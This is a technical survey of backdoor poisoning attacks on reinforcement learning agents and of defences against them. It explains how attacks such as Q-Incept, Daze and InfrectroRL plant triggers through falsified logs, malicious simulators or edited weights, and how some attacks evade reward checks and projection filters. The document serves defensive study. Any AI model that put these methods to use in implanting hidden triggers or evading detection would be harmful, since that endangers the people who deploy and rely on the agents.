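# Detecting Poisoned Reinforcement Learners: Runtime Anomaly Detection and Policy Consistency Checks

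## How a reinforcement learner is poisoned and what a defender can observe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it for game playing, robot control, autonomous driving and traffic management. Because training is long and expensive, many of them outsource it, download a trained agent or train in someone else's simulator. Each of these gives an outsider a chance to plant a backdoor, which lets the agent do its job normally until a chosen cue appears and then makes it act as the attacker wants. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) gave one of the earliest demonstrations, on Atari video games. Researchers have since proposed defences that look for a backdoor in the training data or in the agent's observations, neural network, actions or results. A defender's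 choice among these defences depends on what they can observe.

### Learning from reward

A small grid game called LavaWorld is enough to explain the basic terms. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the game, which comes from an AI-backdoor research programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The agent starts in the top-left corner of a grid and has to reach a green goal square in the bottom-right corner. A line of lava with one safe gap crosses the grid, and stepping into lava ends the episode.

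The state is the complete situation at one moment, including the agent's position and direction and the locations of the lava and the gap. The agent's observation covers only the 7 by 7 block of squares in front of it. At each step the agent picks an action, such as turning or moving forward, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. In LavaWorld, the step that reaches the goal gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × t/T, where t is the current step and T is the most steps an episode allows. Every other step gives zero, including a fall into lava. The reward is therefore higher when the agent reaches the goal sooner. With T = 100, it is 0.82 for a crossing in 20 steps and 0.46 for one in 60.

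The policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and in the systems discussed here it is a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards discounted (a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ a little below 1). The value of a state is the policy's average return from that state onwards. If a LavaWorld policy reaches the goal in 20 steps in nine episodes out of ten, for a return of 0.82 each time, and burns in the tenth, for a return of 0, the undiscounted value of its starting square is 0.9 × 0.82, or about 0.74. Training runs a very large number of episodes and adjusts the network so that actions followed by high returns become more probable.

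The agent learns whatever the observations and rewards support, including a second task that an attacker has mixed in, because nothing in the training procedure refers to what the designer intended.

### What makes a policy backdoored

Training-time poisoning means tampering with the observations, actions, rewards or simulator from which an agent learns. The IARPA evaluators poisoned LavaWorld agents by mixing ordinary training episodes with others in which they shifted the numbers in the agent's view and rewarded it for entering lava. These agents walked to the goal when given ordinary observations and into the lava when given shifted ones. The shift is the trigger, the cue that sets off the implanted behaviour. A trigger can also look ordinary. In a later version of the game, it was a cross of five lava squares, an arrangement that can occur naturally but rarely does.

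Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, define a backdoored policy by two conditions. Write x for an ordinary observation and f(x) for the same observation with the trigger in it. Then

π_backdoored(· | x) ≈ π_clean(· | x)

π_backdoored(· | f(x)) ≈ π_target(· | f(x))

Here π(· | x) gives the probability that a policy assigns to each action when it receives x. The backdoored policy stays close to a clean one unless the trigger is present, in which case it stays close to whatever the attacker wanted.

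Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, state the attacker's two aims slightly differently. Success is the average probability of the attacker's chosen action across triggered states. Stealth is a small average difference, across ordinary states, between the value that the poisoned policy earns and the value that an unpoisoned one earns. This stealth condition is weaker than the first line above, because two LavaWorld agents can walk to the gap by different routes of the same length, so that their values agree but their action probabilities differ on many squares. An attacker who has matched only the values may therefore have left a trace in the actions, which some of the defences depend on.

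Kiourti and colleagues add a third requirement, that a normally trained policy should do about equally well with and without the trigger. This distinguishes a backdoor from a weakness the agent would have had anyway. Neural networks react badly to certain small, carefully computed changes in their input, known as adversarial examples, and an attacker can use these against an agent whose policy nobody has tampered with, by interfering with its sensors after training. Poisoning builds the response into the policy during training, so the attacker only has to show the trigger afterwards.

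From outside, a backdoor can be hard to tell apart from an ordinary weakness to adversarial examples. Reese and colleagues report that a patch that causes a strong misclassification may point to either one, and that poor training also produced many false positives. The evaluators therefore made their test models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. This made the experiment cleaner, but it also made detection easier than it would be on an arbitrary policy from the internet.

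### Two standard attacks, and why ordinary tests miss them

Researchers test most defences against one or both of two attacks. One of these, TrojDRL, alters the images and rewards an agent receives during training. Kiourti and colleagues tested it on agents that learn Atari games from the screen. They put a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of a few training images and, on those images only, changed the reward so that the attacker's chosen action looked like the best one. The poisoning rate, the share of training steps that the attacker alters, was 0.025% (20,000 steps out of 80 million). With the patch on the screen, the trained agents took the chosen action 99% to 100% of the time. In a stronger version, the attacker also overrides some of the agent's actions during training. An untargeted variant makes the agent act erratically instead of taking one chosen action.

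The other attack, *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), targets two-player contests between simulated bodies, such as sumo wrestling or running past a blocker, where the attacker cannot edit the victim's view directly. The trigger is the opponent's behaviour, which in the main experiments is standing still for a while, and the victim responds by losing as fast as it can. The attacker alters the example games from which the victim learns, so that some show competent play and others show a player collapsing after the trigger moves. The victim has to lose quickly because its network's memory of the trigger fades once the trigger has passed. This attack used far more poisoned data than TrojDRL. In a race between four-legged bodies, the victim still won 44.2% of games at a poisoning rate of 10%, and 26.0% at a rate of 40%.

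A backdoor in a single agent can make a whole cooperative team fail, as Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) showed in *BLAST*.

The table compares clean and backdoored policies. The Breakout figures come from Kiourti and colleagues and the win rates from Wang and colleagues.

| Task and measure | Clean policy | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, game states until a lost life | 613 | 660 | 24 |
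| Run to Goal (four-legged), wins | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass, wins | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo, wins | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

An ordinary performance test averages the policy's results over many episodes, so it measures the middle column. In Breakout the poisoned agent lasted longer than the clean one, but both figures vary so much from game to game that the difference means little. Sumo is the exception, with a seven-point gap over 1,000 games that is larger than chance would usually produce. But a buyer who has only the backdoored policy has no clean one to compare it with, and would probably conclude that the agent was mediocre at wrestling.

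Encountering the trigger by accident during testing does not help a defender much either. Yu and colleagues measured a mean Breakout score of 445 for backdoored agents without the trigger and 33 with it. One triggered episode in a test of 1,000 would lower the mean by about 0.4 points, which is small compared with the spread of about 125 in ordinary scores.

An attacker can poison a reinforcement learner without altering its rewards. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) tampered with the simulator instead, which in many robotics set-ups never handles rewards. They then transferred the backdoor to a real wheeled robot, the first such transfer to hardware. The robot normally avoided another vehicle at a crossing, but when the trigger appeared, it accelerated and crashed.

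### Where a defender can look

The earliest place a defender can look for poisoning is the training data, meaning the logged observations, actions and rewards, but a buyer of a finished policy rarely has these logs. Kiourti and colleagues point out that defences based on training data are unavailable when the contractor who does the training is also the attacker. They remain possible when the client ran the training and only the environment was compromised.

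Once the agent is running, the defender can inspect each observation before it reaches the policy. This requires only black-box access, meaning that the defender sees the policy's inputs and outputs but not its parameters. Most such filters also need a set of clean observations to define what is normal. In LavaWorld, a view full of shifted numbers would stand out against that set. When the trigger is an opponent standing still in a sumo ring, however, there is no patch to find because the opponent is a legitimate part of the scene.

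To inspect activity inside the network, a defender needs the model's parameters, or at least a way to read its internal signals while the policy runs. A vendor who offers an agent only through an online interface will not provide either. Many defences still require such access. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) compares nine defences, including its own, and lists six that need the model's parameters and five that need clean data.

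A defender with only black-box access can still observe the agent's actions. Some interfaces give the probability of every action, which the method of Yu and colleagues uses. Others give only the action taken, and *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) is designed to work with that alone. Both methods compare the agent with a clean baseline, a record of how it behaves when no trigger is present. Guo and Huang assume that the defender has a clean environment in which to record this baseline. This is a strong assumption, because someone has to know that the environment contains no trigger. If the trigger appears during recording, the attacker's behaviour will be recorded as normal.

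Finally, a defender can observe outcomes such as rewards, returns, wins and crashes. A bad outcome in the real world comes too late to prevent the harm, so defenders who rely on outcomes try to provoke the failure in a simulator first. Chen and colleagues' defender has a simulator but no parameters, training data or clean data, and searches for sequences of opponent moves that make the agent's return collapse. The simulator has to be trustworthy, and an attacker can poison one supplied by the vendor, as the robot experiment showed.

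Timing also limits what a defender can do. Step-level detection flags a single action as the agent chooses it, while episode-level detection flags a whole episode, normally after it has ended. In LavaWorld, step-level detection can raise an alarm while the agent is still next to the lava, but episode-level detection can only help explain the failure afterwards. Guo and Huang make this objection to SHINE, an earlier defence that needs the complete episode before it can identify suspicious steps. The delay matters much less for vetting an agent before deployment.

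### Measuring a detector

A detector scores each case and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold the defender chooses. Recall is the share of triggered cases that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. In tests on the Atari game Pong against the attack Rathbun and colleagues published in 2025, Guo and Huang measured a recall of 0.753 and a false positive rate of 0.101. Their main test set held 10,000 steps, drawn evenly from benign and backdoored policies. If a set of that size had 5,000 triggered and 5,000 harmless steps, these rates would correspond to alarms on 3,765 triggered steps and 505 harmless ones.

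| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered steps | 3,765 | 1,235 | 5,000 |
| Harmless steps | 505 | 4,495 | 5,000 |

The detector misses about a quarter of the triggered steps and interrupts one harmless step in ten. Of the 4,270 alarms, 88% are genuine, but that figure depends on half of the steps being triggered, and triggers are rare in real use.

Lowering the threshold catches more triggered steps but also disturbs more harmless ones, so it is awkward to compare two detectors at a single setting. Most papers therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a random triggered case a higher score than a random harmless one. Suppose three triggered steps score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless steps score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The triggered step scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs,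 so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the Pong test above, the AUROC was 0.843.

According to Reese and colleagues, the IARPA programme first scored detectors by cross entropy, which heavily penalizes confident wrong probabilities. Teams whose detectors were mostly right then spent their time adjusting the probabilities, for example by clipping them away from 0 and 1. The programme later switched to AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, so these adjustments no longer helped.

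AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most triggers at the only false positive rate an operator would tolerate. The IARPA teams' AUROCs also cannot be compared with Guo and Huang's, because the teams had to decide whether a whole model contained a backdoor, whereas Guo and Huang score individual steps.

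## Checking rewards and training data

The simplest poisoning detector flags any logged reward below the lowest or above the highest reward possible in the environment. It has no threshold to tune, and its false positive rate is zero because genuine rewards never fall outside that range. Rathbun and colleagues described this check in the 2025 paper that introduced their Q-Incept attack. They note that many training programs already clip every reward to a fixed interval, which keeps outsized rewards from reaching the learner even if nobody notices them.

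### Why altered rewards tend to be extreme

An example from the same work shows why such a crude check can work. An agent chooses once between two actions. The first ends the episode with no reward, and the second leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. With a discount factor γ, the second action has a return of γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. The attacker wants the agent to take the first action, and so lose that return, whenever the trigger is present.

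TrojDRL, the Atari attack, replaces the reward on triggered steps with a fixed +c if the agent takes the attacker's action and −c if it does not. In the example, the attacker's action has a return of c and the other action has a return of −c + 99. For the attacker's action to have the higher return, c has to exceed 49.5, while the environment's natural rewards run from 0 to 1. The closer γ is to 1, the larger c has to be.

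Fixed payments can also spoil the agent's ordinary behaviour. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, constructed a case in which the agent learns to prefer a slow path over a fast one because of the extra reward it collects on triggered steps. Their own attack works out a separate reward for each triggered step:

r = 1[the agent took the attacker's action] − γV(s′)

The first term is 1 if the agent took the attacker's action and 0 otherwise, and V(s′) is the value of the next state. The subtracted term cancels the agent's future return, leaving only the first term. An agent that maximizes its return under these rewards provably always takes the attacker's action when it sees the trigger and still plays optimally otherwise. But the subtracted term is as large as the future return it cancels, so in the example the reward for the other action becomes −99.

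The table works through the example with γ = 0.99.

| Method | Altered reward (attacker's action / other action) | Return of attacker's action | Return of other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 0 | 99 |
| Fixed rewards, c = 50 | +50 / −50 | 50 | 49 |
| SleeperNets | +1 / −99 | 1 | 0 |
| Either attack, held to the natural range | 1 / 0 | 1 | 99 |

Natural rewards in the Atari game Q*bert lie between 0 and 1. Under these two attacks, Rathbun and colleagues recorded rewards from −5 to +6, which the range check would catch immediately.

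Enforcing the range takes one line of code, and it also greatly weakens the attacks. When the researchers limited TrojDRL to natural rewards, its agents took the attacker's action on only 22.5% of triggered steps in Q*bert and 4.4% in Frogger. For SleeperNets, the rates were 55.6% and 0%. In their later work on malicious simulators, Rathbun and colleagues ran both attacks on the same games at the same poisoning rate, but with a reward constant of 5. The rates were then 88.2% and 95.7% for TrojDRL, and 100% in both games for SleeperNets.

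This check does not always work. In Breakout, both attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time even when the poisoned rewards stayed within the natural range. The attacker wanted the player to stand still, which barely hurts the player on any single step, so a small reward for doing so was enough. The check also misses poisoned rewards that match ordinary ones. TrojDRL originally used rewards of +1 and −1, which in Pong are the normal rewards for winning and losing a point.

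### Actions that never happened

Q-Incept keeps every reward within the range that the attacker has seen so far, and falsifies the record of what the agent did. After an episode ends, the attacker looks for steps where the agent's action turned out well. In some of these, the attacker adds the trigger to the logged observation and replaces the logged action with the one they want to implant. This gives the learner false evidence that the implanted action led to a good result when the trigger was present.

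In the falsified log of the two-action example, the action that ends the episode appears to return 100, which is an immediate reward of 1 plus the 99 that the other action earned. It therefore looks better than the other action, even though every reward is still between 0 and 1.

The next table shows the share of triggered steps on which the agent took the attacker's action when all three attacks were restricted to natural rewards.

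| Environment | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Simulated robot car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Computer network defence | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Merging onto a highway | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

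The attack's success depends mostly on the falsified actions. When Rathbun and colleagues left them out and kept everything else, the attack's success rate in the network defence task stayed below 5%.

Highway merging was the most resistant to attack. All its rewards are positive, so the attacker has no penalties to use, and a crash ends the episode and loses all later rewards. The researchers suggest that designers could deliberately build environments this way. I would not rely on this much, because an attacker who started with a fully trained estimate of each action's value reached 93.4% on the same task.

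Q-Incept, the attack Guo and Huang later used to test their runtime monitor in Pong, still leaves a log that doesn't match the actions the agent took. A defender with a second record of those actions could compare the two, and a single false entry would be enough to prove tampering. The logged action is false on roughly half of the poisoned steps, and in the network defence task the share rose to about 87% by the end of training. A Q*bert run of 15 million steps would contain some 20,000 false entries at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, and about 2,000 at 0.03%, the lowest rate at which the attack still worked reliably.

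A defender could check rewards the same way, by recalculating each one from an untouched record of the game. Q-Incept pushes rewards on poisoned steps to the top or bottom of the range, so the recalculated reward would often differ from the logged one. A defender with a trusted simulator could also restart it from a logged state, apply the logged action and see whether the logged next state follows. Rathbun and colleagues tested none of these comparisons. All of them need a record that the attacker cannot reach. This attacker has already broken into the training machine, so a second copy on that machine is weak evidence. A simulator on separate hardware could keep its own list of the actions it received.

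Slow training is another, cruder clue, because the attacker has to train an extra network alongside the victim's. On one desktop computer, training ran at 730 steps per second, compared with 1,038 under SleeperNets. The researchers acknowledge that a victim might notice the slowdown, but they expect that running the two networks in parallel would remove much of it.

### Honest rewards from a dishonest simulator

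Comparing the log with the simulator's own list works only if the simulator can be trusted. In Daze, an attack that Rathbun and colleagues published in 2026, the simulator is malicious. The attacker can neither read nor change the rewards, which the victim's own code calculates.

The simulator occasionally inserts the trigger into what the agent sees. If the agent responds with the attacker's action, the simulator removes the trigger and lets the agent continue. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for several steps. Random actions work badly for almost any task, so the agent's return falls, and it gradually learns to favour the attacker's action. Every reward correctly reflects what happened in the simulation.

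At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Daze agents took the attacker's action on 97.6% to 99.9% of triggered steps in four Atari games. At a rate of 1%, they did so on 92.4% to 98.5% of triggered steps in three tasks with simulated bodies. Actions in those tasks are continuous, so an attack counted as successful if every control was within 0.2 of its target. The random steps added 0.12% to 0.23% to training time in the Atari games and up to 2.3% elsewhere. Ordinary performance mostly stayed within the normal variation between training runs.

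The robot policies reached 92.3% and 93.2% in simulation. One drove the wheeled robot that crashed at the crossing, and the other controlled a larger robot that carried a ball on a plate to a table. When the researchers hung a plus-shaped piece of foam in the larger robot's view, the robot turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The hardware evidence consists of videos and velocity recordings from a couple of runs per task, which show that the backdoor can still work on a real robot but not how often it does.

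Checking the range of the rewards or recalculating them finds nothing here. Comparing the log with the agent's choices also fails, because the log correctly records what the agent chose. The mismatch is between the action the agent chose and the one the simulator executed, which is visible only inside the simulator. A defender would have to infer the executed action from the movement, using an independent physics model to test whether the chosen action could have produced the change in state at each step.

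There should be plenty for such a test to detect. In Hopper, a one-legged hopping body, training lasted 2 million steps, and random actions replaced the agent's choices on about 6,000 of them (0.3%). When the agent takes the attacker's action, the published version of Daze also leaves a trace by returning the same state without advancing the simulation, so the body stays still for one step. At a poisoning rate of 1%, this could happen up to 20,000 times.

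The attacker cannot shrink this trace at will. When Rathbun and colleagues reduced the setting that controls how long the random actions last from 8 to 1, the attack's success rate in Hopper fell from 86–94% to 25–40%.

The harder problem is that honest simulators also add noise. Engineers often add it to observations and actions during training so that a robot will cope with the real world, a practice called domain randomization. If an honest simulator disturbed 5% of actions, Hopper would have 100,000 disturbed steps, and 6,000 more would not stand out. The defender would then need to check whether the disturbances depend on what the agent just did. Honest noise should occur regardless of the agent's choice, while under Daze the random actions follow every response to the trigger except one.

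The defender does not know which observations contain the trigger, and a search through many combinations of observation and action will turn up some patterns by chance. Rathbun and colleagues also propose looking for these correlations and expect false positives to be a problem, but they did not test the idea. For now they recommend simulators whose code the user can read, though they admit that an attacker could hide the mechanism among ordinary randomization features.

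An attacker can also plant a backdoor without controlling the simulator. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) did this through a downloaded opponent that makes only legal moves. The opponent occasionally stands still for four steps. If the victim then responds with the attacker's chosen moves, the opponent starts losing on purpose, and the victim collects genuine rewards for winning. When the opponent started this routine with a probability of 3%, the trigger worked 91.3% of the time in a boxing game against a victim whose network had memory. In Pong, against a victim whose network had no memory, it worked 34.4% of the time.

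The actions, states and rewards in the resulting log are all real. Liu and colleagues report that training statistics such as average return and episode length look the same with and without the attack, but their memoryless Pong agent had an average return during training of 19.4 without the attack and 15.8 with it. A defender who had trained against other opponents might notice that gap, though one with a single training run would have no other average return to compare. A more direct check would be to test whether the opponent's play collapses after particular moves by the victim.

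Further training against normal opponents did not reliably remove the trigger's effect. In Surround, a game in which players try to trap each other, 128,000 additional steps reduced the trigger's success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

### Screening a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns without interacting with an environment, from a fixed log that somebody else collected, usually because trial and error would be too expensive or dangerous. A buyer rarely has a simulator or a second record to check the log against, and so has to judge the data largely by how it looks.

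BAFFLE, which Gong and colleagues published in 2024, hides a trigger in a dataset of this kind. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack that does comparable damage by altering 1% of the data, against 10% for BAFFLE. It implants no trigger but makes the agent perform badly, cutting average reward by 83% across four tasks. The attack finds sequences of behaviour that are rare in the data, such as a turn amid long stretches of straight driving, and changes their values by at most 5% so that they resemble common ones. The agent then has too few examples to learn the rare behaviour.

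Zhou and colleagues ran GradCon, a general-purpose anomaly detector, on data that was 5% poisoned. It caught about a quarter of the altered entries, and roughly twelve of every thirteen alarms were false. Its F1 score, which combines those two measures, averaged 12.5%, compared with more than 87% on other datasets. It scored almost the same on clean data, at 12.0%, so the alarms were almost unrelated to the poisoning.

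This result covers only one detector and one attack. A backdoor may be easier to find than Zhou and colleagues' changes, which have no common element. An attacker has to repeat a trigger for an agent to learn it, and a defender can search for that repetition.

However, their result exposes a problem with removing outliers. A filter that discards unusual entries will also discard rare but genuine behaviour, and losing rare behaviour is what ruined these agents. A careless filter could therefore cause some of the same damage as the attack. The researchers also tried deleting the rare sequences, but this attack was less effective than altering them.

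They suggest checking instead whether each step in a sequence follows plausibly from the one before, but did not test this. The check resembles the physics check on a dishonest simulator and would need similar precision. To detect a 5% change in a state, the defender's model must predict states with less than 5% error.

A defender who has a small amount of trusted data can check the rest against it. In *dataRLsec*, Pandian and Kshetri (2026) propose training a classifier to distinguish trusted from suspect data, then weighting each suspect trajectory by how closely it resembles the trusted data. If the classifier is trained on equal amounts of both and gives a trajectory a probability d of being trusted, the density ratio of trusted to suspect data is d/(1 − d). This ratio is 1 when d = 0.5 and about 0.11 when d = 0.1. The agent then learns by imitating the data, and trajectories with higher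 weights count for more.

This is gentler than deletion, but a trusted set that lacks some rare manoeuvre will still push genuine examples of it towards zero. It also depends on the classifier seeing a difference, which is exactly what GradCon failed to do. Pandian and Kshetri acknowledge that clean reference data may not exist in a given field and that finely crafted poison could defeat the method. They publish no measurements of how well it works, so it is best read as a proposal. (Training separate agents on separate portions of the data is another option, and does not require anybody to recognize the poison.)

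Pandian and Kshetri's scheme also protects the trusted set with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Before each training run, the program recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. This check is reliable and takes little compute, but it only reveals changes made after the first hash. The program creates a new hash whenever it finds none on file, and if the data is already poisoned at that point, every later check will pass.

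### Backdoors that bypass the data

A policy trained on a perfect dataset can still be compromised. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated two attacks that enter elsewhere in the supply chain.

The TrojanentRL attack hides in the rollout buffer, the software component that stores the agent's recent experience until the learner uses it. A compromised buffer changes observations and rewards as they pass through. A defender who inspects the data as it leaves the environment will find nothing wrong, and retraining from scratch with the same software implants the backdoor again. But the altered data exists briefly inside the program, so checking what the learner receives, or comparing the buffer's input with its output, could in principle reveal it. The attack worked much better in Pong, where the agent took the attacker's action 97.2% of the time, than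 in Space Invaders, where it did so only 23.5% of the time.

Even a complete and accurate training log contains no trace of InfrectroRL, because the attack adds its backdoor after training ends. The attacker edits some of the finished policy's weights so that a narrow path through the network responds to the trigger and drives the output towards the chosen action. This takes minutes of computing and no training data.

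Vyas and colleagues measured success rates of 99.25% to 100% across six Atari games. On ordinary observations the edited path is inactive, so the policy behaves like the original with a few neurons missing. The edited policy kept all its normal performance in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, but only about 85% in Q*bert and 87% in Seaquest. A buyer who knew the original's scores might notice those losses.

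SHINE and BIRD, two defences that retrain the policy, did not remove the InfrectroRL backdoor. In Breakout, agents poisoned with InfrectroRL scored an average of 5 after treatment with SHINE and 17 after BIRD, compared with 330 and 275 for agents poisoned with TrojDRL.

Hashes are more useful for checking weights than for checking training data. If the original trainer publishes a hash of the finished weights, a buyer can detect any later edit, including one by an intermediary who uploads an altered copy under a similar name. The hash won't reveal a backdoor that the trainer planted before computing it.

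## Screening observations and network activity

Whether a backdoor comes from the data, the software or edited weights, it can't do harm until its trigger reaches the agent. A filter between the environment and the policy may remove the trigger, and a monitor inside the network may detect the response to it.

### Projecting observations onto clean directions

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the filter that most later work tests against. The filter is meant for a defender who has downloaded a policy, lacks the resources to retrain it, and can run it for a while somewhere the attacker cannot show the trigger. For example, a car owner could test-drive a downloaded driving policy for a few days in an enclosed facility. The procedure has four steps.

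1. Run the policy in the clean environment and save observations, each written as a list of D numbers.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix of these observations, which records how each pair of numbers varies together, and find its eigenvectors. These are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue λ of each one measures how much the clean observations vary along it.
3. Keep the d directions with the largest eigenvalues. Together they span what Bharti and colleagues call the safe subspace.
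4. During use, replace every observation with its projection, the nearest point in the safe subspace, and give the policy that instead.

Suppose an observation has three numbers, and in clean play the first two are always equal and the third is always zero, as in (2, 2, 0) or (5, 5, 0). Clean observations then vary only along the direction (1, 1, 0). The table shows what happens to three triggers when the true observation is (4, 4, 0).

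| Trigger | Observation with trigger | After the filter | Share of the trigger's length outside the safe subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 9) | (4, 4, 9) | (4, 4, 0) | 100% |
| (3, 0, 0) | (7, 4, 0) | (5.5, 5.5, 0) | 71% |
| (3, 3, 0) | (7, 7, 0) | (7, 7, 0) | 0% |

The filter removes the first trigger completely and the second partly. It leaves the third untouched, because clean observations also vary in that direction.

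Bharti and colleagues tested the filter on two Atari games. In Boxing, the agent read 32 numbers from the game's memory, and the trigger set an unused one, always zero in normal play, to 255. This is a larger version of the case in the first row of the table. The filter needed no more than 24 clean samples to restore the agent's normal score. In Breakout, the agent saw four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels, so D was 28,224. The trigger was a 6-by-6-pixel square in the top left of the image. With about 33,000 clean observations and some 20,000 directions kept, the filter again restored the normal score. Each average came from only 20 episodes, but the scores with and without the filter were far apart.

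### What the guarantee requires

The filter has a mathematical guarantee, which is rare among these defences. The guarantee rests on three main assumptions: the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions, the policy is optimal when no trigger is present, and the policy is smooth. Smooth means that a small change in the observation can change the action probabilities only by a limited amount, set by a constant L.

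Under the first assumption, the projection of an observation with the trigger equals the projection of the same observation without it. The trigger therefore has no effect on the policy at all, however the attacker varies it from step to step. What remains is the damage done by the filter itself:

V* − V_filtered ≤ L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

V* is the value of the best possible policy, and V_filtered is the value of the filtered policy under attack. The first term on the right is the cost of discarding real detail along with the trigger. The second, ε, is the cost of estimating the directions from a limited sample, and the theorem holds with high probability if the number of clean observations is of the order of

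D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

This number is enormous for an Atari game. If γ = 0.99 and rewards are between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 100. For an ε of 1, which is 1% of that maximum, the formula gives 28,224 × 10⁸ (about 2.8 trillion) clean observations, some 86 million times as many as the experiment used. The full theorem also multiplies the formula by several other quantities, including d, which is about 20,000 here.

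The same calculation can be used to find ε from the number of observations. With 33,000 observations, and ignoring the other quantities, ε is about 9,300. Since the filter can lose at most 100, this bound is uninformative. The filter can still work with far fewer observations than the theorem requires, as it did in Breakout, but the evidence for this is experimental.

Choosing how many directions to keep is also difficult. The first term is a reason to keep almost all of them, since with γ = 0.99 it multiplies any lost detail by 10,000. Bharti and colleagues therefore discarded only directions with an eigenvalue below 10⁻¹⁰. But keeping too many directions lets the trigger back in, and their scores fell when they kept either more or fewer than the best number. They suggest setting the cutoff where the eigenvalues drop sharply, which in Breakout was near 20,000 directions.

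### A trigger made from ordinary parts

An attacker can avoid the discarded directions by building the trigger from things that belong in the scene. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, did this in Breakout, where the player knocks tiles out of a wall with a ball. Their trigger was a missing tile, in a position where the gap would look normal but could not practically arise in play. They call a trigger in-distribution when it combines ordinary elements of the environment in a way that almost never occurs naturally. The lava cross in the later version of LavaWorld is another example.

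The agent was trained with TrojDRL, so only the trigger differed from earlier tests. When the trigger was a plain white square, the filter worked as claimed, and the agent scored above its clean baseline. With the missing tile as the trigger, filtering produced no visible improvement. Changing the number of directions did not help much either. The score rose slightly with more than 25,000 directions but showed no sign of a real recovery up to 28,000, which is almost the whole space.

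Tiles disappear all the time in Breakout, so the difference between a present tile and a missing one is a normal direction of variation. A subspace that contains two directions also contains every combination of them, including combinations that never occur in play. The filter can therefore block kinds of change that clean play never shows, but not unusual combinations of normal changes. The missing tile doesn't contradict Bharti and colleagues' guarantee, because it breaks the guarantee's first assumption, but the attacker decides whether that assumption holds.

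In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) measured how the filter fails as more of the trigger falls inside the safe subspace. Their agents manage mobile networks in which operators can buy control software from outside vendors. Each observation contains eight measurements, such as bit rate and error rate, at each of the last 20 time steps, for 160 numbers in all. The filter kept 20 directions.

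In their main test, the researchers removed any part of each trigger that lay inside the safe subspace. The filter then recovered 100% of the return lost to each of four attacks, which is close to what the algebra guarantees. The table shows the results of a second test, in which they left the triggers whole, along with results for an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an observation (here to 24 numbers) and then reconstructs it. The BadRL attack poisons only the steps where a wrong action does the most harm.

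| Attack | Share of trigger outside the safe subspace | Lost return recovered by the filter | Lost return recovered by the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

These shares compare lengths, as in the three-number example, so they understate what gets through. When 67.4% of a trigger's length is outside the subspace, the part inside is still 74% as long as the whole trigger, by Pythagoras' theorem. Uddin and colleagues propose that operators use the share to judge whether the filter will protect them, but calculating it requires knowing the trigger, and a defender who knew the trigger would have little need for the filter.

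The autoencoder does better because it can learn a curved region of normal observations, while the projection can only learn a flat one. But its results are less impressive than they look, because the agent in this experiment chooses between two actions, one that maintains service and one that harms it, and the first is always right. A filter that replaced every observation with the same ordinary one would probably have scored 100% too. The test therefore shows that the autoencoder hides the trigger, but not that it preserves the detail an agent needs for a harder job. The same objection applies to the main test's finding that the filter recovered everything after only eight clean samples.

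Uddin and colleagues also fitted the filter to supposedly clean data in which 10% of the observations contained the trigger. When the triggers were left whole, recovery against BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero because the filter had learned the trigger as a normal direction.

### Conflicting results in Atari

Researchers disagree about how well the filter works, even against simple patches. Bharti and colleagues and Vyas and colleagues both found that it restored normal play in Breakout. In 2026, Yu and colleagues compared it with their own defence and found that it performed badly with or without the trigger. The next table shows their average scores over 1,000 episodes.

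| Game | No filter, no trigger | No filter, trigger | Filter, no trigger | Filter, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 212 | 221 |
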